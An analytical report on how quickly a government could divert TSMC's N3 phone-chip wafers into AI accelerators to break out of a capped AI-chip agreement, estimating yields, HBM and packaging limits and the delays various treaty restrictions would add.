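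South Korea's president can issue emergency economic orders when there is no time to wait for parliament. Kim Young-sam did so in 1993 to ban bank accounts under false names. In a shortage, ministers can use the Price Stabilization Act to direct production and shipments for a limited period. They applied it to masks in 2020 and to urea, which diesel lorries need, in 2021. They are not known to have applied it to advanced chips. In a breakout, an order covering memory could matter more than one covering Samsung's processors, because two of the three HBM makers are South Korean.

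Any of these orders would probably also release TSMC from its contracts. Force majeure clauses excuse a supplier that fails to deliver because of events outside its control, and they commonly list government orders as such events. If Taiwan told TSMC to stop making iPhone processors, TSMC would probably owe Apple no damages, though it might have to return prepayments. TSMC couldn't use the clause just because Nvidia had offered a higher price. An American order aimed at a fab in Taiwan would be a harder case, because TSMC might have been free to refuse it.

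### Contracts in a commercial shift and in a breakout

For a profit-seeking foundry, contracts mainly affect when it shifts capacity. It can fill its customers' firm orders, then offer them fewer wafers in the next round of planning. Nearly all of Apple's manufacturing purchase obligations fall due within a year, which suggests that firm orders delay a shift by months rather than years. Reserved capacity can last longer, and so can a foundry's reluctance to anger a customer it will need again. TSMC's allocation of N3 capacity in 2026 fits this pattern, since AI companies got most of the growth while Apple apparently kept what it had planned for.

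In a breakout, a government with authority over the fab could issue a diversion order within days, without waiting for existing purchase orders to run out, and leave the courts to settle compensation later. Even a bill of $70 billion might not deter a government that believed it was racing for a decisive advantage. The order could still fail if managers and engineers refused to carry it out or if key suppliers were abroad. No government has ordered a leading-edge foundry to replace one customer's chips with another's, so the claim that contracts would hardly slow a government rests on law and on precedents from simpler industries.

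Apple's contract might do more to reveal a breakout than to delay it. Kundojjala and colleagues report that Apple has placed hundreds of engineers at TSMC's headquarters. They would probably notice within days if new iPhone wafers stopped entering the line. The first full-rate accelerator wafers would come out of an N3 fab about four months later. A government that wanted to keep its breakout secret would do better to start with idle lines, or with wafers already allocated to an accelerator company it controlled, than to take Apple's slots.

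## A breakout from the MIRI draft agreement: how many accelerators diverted wafers could yield

A government that took Apple's wafer slots would still have to turn the wafers into finished accelerators. How many it could finish would depend on what limits an agreement had placed on packaging, memory and wafers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, is a useful test case because it would allow a cap on accelerators without restricting phone-chip production lines.

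### What Article VI limits

Under Article VI of the draft, published in November 2025, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of the plants that make AI chips. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of logic dies and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips reached declared data centres. Any production that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop.

Paragraph 7 lets the agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, cap how many AI chips the members make in a year. The cap should leave enough for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". The Council does not have to set a cap, and because it decides by consensus, either country could block one.

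Paragraph 7 is meant to prevent a build-up of excess production capacity that would allow a rapid breakout. But an annual limit applies to output, which a foundry can cut without removing any machines. Article VI also lets members trade other advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, with each other. A foundry that lost its accelerator orders could therefore make phone chips on the same lines.

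Paragraph 3 might even reduce oversight of those lines, because a plant's monitoring ends once its owner has repurposed it to the technical body's satisfaction. But the draft also covers plants that are "potentially producing" AI chips, which would describe any N3 line. It leaves the exact definition to an unwritten annex.

Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to have little effect on other products, because inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. In their notes on definitions, however, they acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Nvidia's Groq 3 and Tesla's AI5, for example, use no HBM.

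The draft therefore also requires any cluster with more total computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (Hopper GPUs) to be in a monitored facility. By the draft's measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation, one Rubin GPU counts as about nine H100s, so a cluster of two Rubins would exceed the limit.

If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the draft would fall back on banning the production of new AI chips. The world would lose the benefits of using those chips safely, and inspectors would still have to check that fabs made only other products. Phone-chip lines would also keep running under a ban, so their capacity could still be diverted to AI chips.

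*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, supports the case for monitoring at the factory. It argues that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, because so few plants make them. Monitoring would give other governments early warning of a diversion but would not slow it.

### Accelerators per wafer

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

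gross dies ≈ πr² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where r is the wafer's radius, d its diameter and A the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a die of 800 square millimetres on a 300-millimetre wafer, this gives

88.4 − 23.6 ≈ 65

A Rubin GPU contains two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Epoch AI puts typical die yields on advanced nodes at 50–85%, with larger dies towards the lower end. Packaging now wastes much less. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported in May that fewer than 2% of packages were failing.

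The table applies a range of die yields and a packaging loss of 2%. Its last column also counts the other large chips in a Rubin server. Each rack of 72 GPUs also has 36 Vera processors and 36 switch chips, all made on N3. If each of these contains one die as large as a GPU die, the rack needs three large dies per GPU.

| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Accelerators per wafer, GPU dies only | Accelerators per wafer, with processors and switches |
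|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 50% | 33 | 16 | 11 |
| 70% | 46 | 22 | 15 |
| 85% | 55 | 27 | 18 |

The SemiAnalysis estimate is much lower. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving 25% of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 would yield about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs (about six per wafer) or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s (about 14 per wafer).

They don't explain the Rubin figure, but it probably includes the other chips in the server. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Patel said that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity needs about 55,000 N3 wafers. If each GPU and its share of the server use 2.4–3 kilowatts, a gigawatt supports roughly 330,000–420,000 GPUs, or six to eight per wafer.

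Processors and switches don't fully explain the gap, since the calculation with three large dies still gives 11 Rubins per wafer at a 50% yield. Getting down to six would require a yield of about 30%, or as much silicon per GPU as five large dies. Smaller N3 chips, such as those that connect servers to the network, and low early yields could each explain some of the difference. SemiAnalysis hasn't published a breakdown, so the rest remains unexplained.

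### Logic wafers and the scarcest input

Epoch AI's component estimates show how many more accelerators extra wafers could have yielded in 2025. To estimate the supply of logic wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre nodes by estimated wafer prices, then added an allowance for other foundries. It based its estimate of HBM supply on Micron's stated market sizes, and its estimate of packaging capacity on industry reports. It then used chip sales, inventories, die sizes and yields to estimate how much of each input Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had used.

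The result was about 12% of logic wafers and over 90% of both CoWoS capacity and HBM. Epoch AI later revised these shares to about 10% of logic, 87% of CoWoS and 90% of HBM.

If accelerators use a share s of logic wafers, giving them every wafer multiplies their supply of logic by at most

1 ÷ s

At a 12% share, the ceiling is 8.3 times. On N3 in 2026, where AI products took just under 60% of output, it is about 1.7 times. The formula assumes that an accelerator design exists for every diverted wafer and that the new wafers are as productive as the old ones.

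The same formula applies to packaging and HBM, and the input with the lowest ceiling limits finished output. At a 90% share of HBM, the ceiling is 1.1, so diverting every leading-edge wafer in 2025 would have raised accelerator output by only about 11% unless HBM supply also grew. By the last quarter, the four designers used 97% of HBM, which left room for a rise of only 3%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a "softer constraint" in those years because AI companies could outbid other buyers for wafers. They couldn't get more HBM this way because hardly anyone else was buying it. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

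However, memory makers could convert some of their ordinary production to HBM, and a government that stopped phone production would free memory as well as processors. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would release about 27,690 million gigabits of memory, equal to nearly 80% of the HBM needed in 2026. But HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabit as ordinary memory, so the freed wafers would make only about 20–27% of that year's HBM. Stopping production of all consumer devices would roughly double the HBM supply.

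Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity needs about 170,000 memory wafers, or about three for every N3 wafer. A government that diverted 72,000 N3 wafers a month from phones and PCs would also need more than 200,000 memory wafers a month.

### Three cases and their assumptions

How much the scarcest input matters in a breakout depends on what happened to packaging and HBM capacity beforehand. The calculations below compare the late-2026 market, which has no cap, with two versions of a capped world. Owners keep all their packaging and HBM capacity available in the "ready" version, but only enough for the permitted output in the "shrunk" version.

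*TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), based on a Taiwanese report, forecasts CoWoS capacity of 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, above the 90,000–110,000 that Epoch AI uses. A Rubin package needs room for two large dies, eight HBM stacks and some smaller dies. If that takes 3,200 square millimetres, the formula for dies per wafer gives about ten packages per CoWoS wafer, or 1.3 million a month at the forecast capacity.

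The HBM estimate starts from figures by Chiam and colleagues, which imply total HBM demand of about 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026. That is enough for 15 million Rubins a year, or 1.25 million a month, at 288 gigabytes each. Manufacturers actually make a mix of accelerators, many with less memory, but the calculations treat them all as Rubins to keep the arithmetic simple.

Expanding packaging takes most of a year. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives equipment lead times of at least seven to nine months, and *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware) gives eight. Monthly CoWoS capacity grew by about 60,000 wafers over 2026, an average of 5,000 each month. At ten packages per wafer, each month's growth is enough to package another 50,000 Rubins a month.

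| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Lines diverted | All of TSMC's N3 lines, 180,000 wafers a month |
| Product | Rubin, with masks ready and qualification passed |
| Accelerators per N3 wafer, including the other server chips | 10 |
| Time in the fab | 16 weeks, without hot lots |
| Finished wafer to shipped accelerator | 10 weeks, including 8 for packaging, assembly and testing |
| HBM, from wafer to finished stack | 26 weeks |
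| Packaging and HBM available in late 2026 | Enough for 1.25 million Rubins a month |
| New packaging and HBM equipment | 8 months to arrive, 3 to install and qualify |
| Growth in packaging and HBM after that | 50,000 more Rubins a month, each month |
| Permitted output under the cap | 100,000 accelerators a month |

The calculations assume ten weeks from finished wafer to shipment, the shorter of Epoch AI's two estimates. If its 16-week estimate is right, accelerators limited by logic supply would ship about six weeks later.

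Day 0 is the day of the first changed wafer start. The calculations assume that one party controls the fabs, the packaging plants and the HBM makers, that all of them cooperate, and that none has a hidden stock of dies or memory. They exclude any expansion that companies had planned anyway. The totals include accelerators that have shipped but are not yet installed in a data centre.

In the market case, AI products already use 60% of N3, so the party can divert the remaining 72,000 wafers a month. Accelerators also use 90% of packaging and HBM, and taking the other 10% from other customers would support 125,000 more Rubins a month. That figure is generous, given how tight both inputs were. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that outside packaging firms were also adding capacity, but Chen still found CoWoS in short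 supply in September.

In both capped cases, permitted accelerators use 10,000 N3 wafers a month, under 6% of the total, and consumer chips use the other 170,000. Because a strict cap leaves accelerators with such a small share, diversion could increase their logic supply by a much larger factor. Full diversion would multiply the supply of accelerator wafers by 18.

### Output month by month

The table gives the extra accelerators shipped each month, beyond what the party would have made without a diversion.

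| Month | Late-2026 market | Cap, capacity ready | Cap, capacity shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–8 | 125,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–16 | 125,000 | 1,150,000 | 0 |
| 17 | 175,000 | 1,200,000 | 50,000 |
| 18 | 225,000 | 1,250,000 | 100,000 |
| 19 | 275,000 | 1,300,000 | 150,000 |
| 20 | 325,000 | 1,350,000 | 200,000 |
| 21 | 375,000 | 1,400,000 | 250,000 |
| 22 | 425,000 | 1,450,000 | 300,000 |
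| 23 | 475,000 | 1,500,000 | 350,000 |
| 24 | 525,000 | 1,550,000 | 400,000 |
| **Total after 12 months** | **0.75 million** | **4.6 million** | **0** |
| **Total after 24 months** | **4.1 million** | **20.2 million** | **1.8 million** |

No accelerators ship in the first six months because each wafer spends 16 weeks in the fab and takes another ten to become a finished accelerator. In the ready case, waiting for HBM delays the first shipments by two more months. The memory makers have the equipment but have been using their wafers for ordinary memory, so the first new stacks arrive after 26 weeks, and packaging takes another eight.

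New equipment makes no difference until month 17. It takes 11 months to arrive and start running. In the table, finishing the HBM then takes three months, assuming the memory makers have already half-processed their wafers, and packaging takes another two. This schedule is the least certain part of the calculation because memory companies don't publish how quickly they could rebuild HBM capacity.

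The market case adds only about 6% to the 13.5 million accelerators that the industry would make in the first year anyway. At first, the party could turn only 12,500 of the 72,000 wafers it diverted each month into finished accelerators. It would store the dies from the rest, so most of the wafers taken from phone and PC makers would yield no accelerators right away. A sensible government would divert fewer wafers at the start and order packaging equipment immediately.

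In the ready case, the party makes 4.6 million extra accelerators in the first year, compared with a permitted 1.2 million. The diverted wafers could supply 1.7 million accelerators a month, which is still more than packaging and HBM allow, so adding the N5 lines would not raise the total. A two-month stock of HBM would raise the first-year total by about 2.3 million, because shipments could begin in month 7. Inspectors would therefore have good reason to count HBM stacks in warehouses as well as finished accelerators.

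Using SemiAnalysis's figure of six Rubins per wafer changes little. First-year output stays the same in all three cases. In the ready case, dies pile up while the party waits for the first HBM, and this stock covers the shortfall until about month 20. After that, the supply of logic dies limits output, and the two-year total falls from 20.2 million to about 18 million. In the other two cases, the party has far more wafers than it can use. The uncertainty about Rubins per wafer would matter more if packaging and HBM were plentiful.

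In the ready case, electricity could become the limit before chips do. Chu and colleagues report that a board with two Rubins and one Vera processor draws about 4,800 watts. At that rate, 4.6 million Rubins would need about 11 gigawatts, not counting cooling and most of the network. Patel estimated that the United States would add about 20 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2026, but the construction industry might be building far less after years of a production cap. A party might then have more accelerators than it could power.

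The results for the shrunk case may be too favourable to the party because they are based on packaging and HBM growing as fast as packaging did in 2026, when equipment makers had large orders and suppliers had been expanding for years. Under a cap, many of those suppliers would have cut staff or moved to other products. Output could then start later than month 17 and grow more slowly.

### How this compares with a two-to-three-year target

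A September 2026 proposal would design an AI pause around breakout time, much as the old nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The proposal's target is at least two to three years between the AI systems that a pause permits and gravely dangerous ones, such as systems that can improve themselves without human help. The extra time is a safety margin, because AI systems help build their successors, which makes progress hard to predict. An estimated three years could turn out to be one.

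Neither capped case reaches that target through chip production alone. Large shipments begin about eight months after day 0 in the ready case, and small ones begin after about 16 months in the shrunk case. The rest of the two to three years would have to come from the time needed to install the chips, do the research and train the models. But a party could do much of the research while waiting for the chips.

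The party would need relatively few accelerators to break the draft's limits on training. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Patel puts a Rubin's speed at about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 Rubins would pass the limit in less than an hour and a half. A dangerous system might need thousands of times more computation, but even in the shrunk case the party would have its first 100,000 Rubins within two months of the first shipment.

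The accelerators that a party already owns may matter more than those it could make from diverted wafers. A cap of 100,000 a month would allow 3.6 million new accelerators over three years, twice as many as the shrunk case adds in its first two years. If a party withdrew from the agreement and took control of even half of them, it could start using them immediately. In the ready case, however, diversion would more than double the stock of 3.6 million within a year. Limits on packaging and HBM are therefore most useful if the agreement also keeps existing accelerators under close control.

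The protection a delay gives depends on how quickly other countries can respond. In Gan's model, the response window is the time a country needs to catch up minus the time its rival needs to restart its own programme. The model covers computing power that is already installed, but the same subtraction applies here. If a rival also needed eight months to get more accelerators from its own fabs, an eight-month warning would leave it no time to spare. Sanctions, sabotage or a military threat could work faster.

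### Which limits would add the most delay

An agreement could lengthen the delay by restricting packaging, HBM, masks or chip designs. The table compares these restrictions with a fast diversion, in which everything, including HBM, is ready and the first accelerators ship after six months. The figures for masks and designs are based on the estimates above for Blackwell and for moving a chip to another node.

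| Restriction | Time to first volume shipments | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a stock of HBM | 6 months | None |
| Destroy the masks | 7–8 months | 1–2 months |
| No stock of HBM | 8 months | 2 months |
| Shrink packaging, with a stock of HBM | 13 months | 7 months |
| Shrink HBM production, with no stock | 16 months | 10 months |
| No accelerator design for the available lines | 19–31 months | 13–25 months |

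These delays mostly overlap, so the total wait would be shorter than their sum. A party could order packaging equipment, rebuild HBM production and adapt a design at the same time, and shipments would begin once the slowest job was done.

Restrictions on masks would hinder a breakout the least. A mask shop could make a new set in three to six weeks, and a party with the design files could keep a spare set hidden. Destroying masks might still help inspectors detect a breakout, because they could watch the few shops able to make replacements.

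Lacking a suitable chip design would delay a breakout the longest, but that condition is the hardest to create. The Rubin and Blackwell designs already exist, and nobody could be sure that every copy of their files had been deleted. The designs would become useless only once consumer lines had moved to newer nodes, and by then a party might have secretly prepared a new one.

Article VIII of the draft would both hinder and help a breakout that relies on diverted wafers. It restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, so fewer accelerator designs would exist for future nodes. But it also restricts advances in fabricating "AI-relevant chips", and phone chips use the same processes. If that rule kept phone chips on N3, the lines that make them would remain compatible with Rubin indefinitely.

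HBM is the most dependable place to add delay because only three companies make it, it takes half a year to produce, and most of the best accelerators can't work without it. Packaging is easier to replace. Patel describes CoWoS as much simpler than making the chips, and Chiam and colleagues list Amkor, ASE and Intel as alternatives to TSMC, so a limit that covered only TSMC's packaging plants would miss these other suppliers. The draft already counts advanced-packaging machines as AI chip equipment, and the Executive Council would have to approve each transfer between countries.

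Limiting HBM has two weaknesses. Memory makers would keep their ordinary production lines, so they would need to rebuild only the specialised steps for HBM. Inspectors could make that harder to hide by tracking the equipment that stacks memory dies. A party that mainly wanted to run existing models could also choose accelerators without HBM, such as Groq 3.

Paragraph 7 limits annual output, so a cap that followed it literally could leave idle packaging plants and HBM equipment in place, as in the ready case. Extending the cap to packaging and HBM capacity would delay the first large shipments by about eight months and cut the extra accelerators made in two years from about 20 million to fewer than two million. Phone and PC makers would lose little, since AI companies use about 90% of both kinds of capacity. The cost would fall mainly on the equipment's owners, who would want compensation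 for scrapping it.
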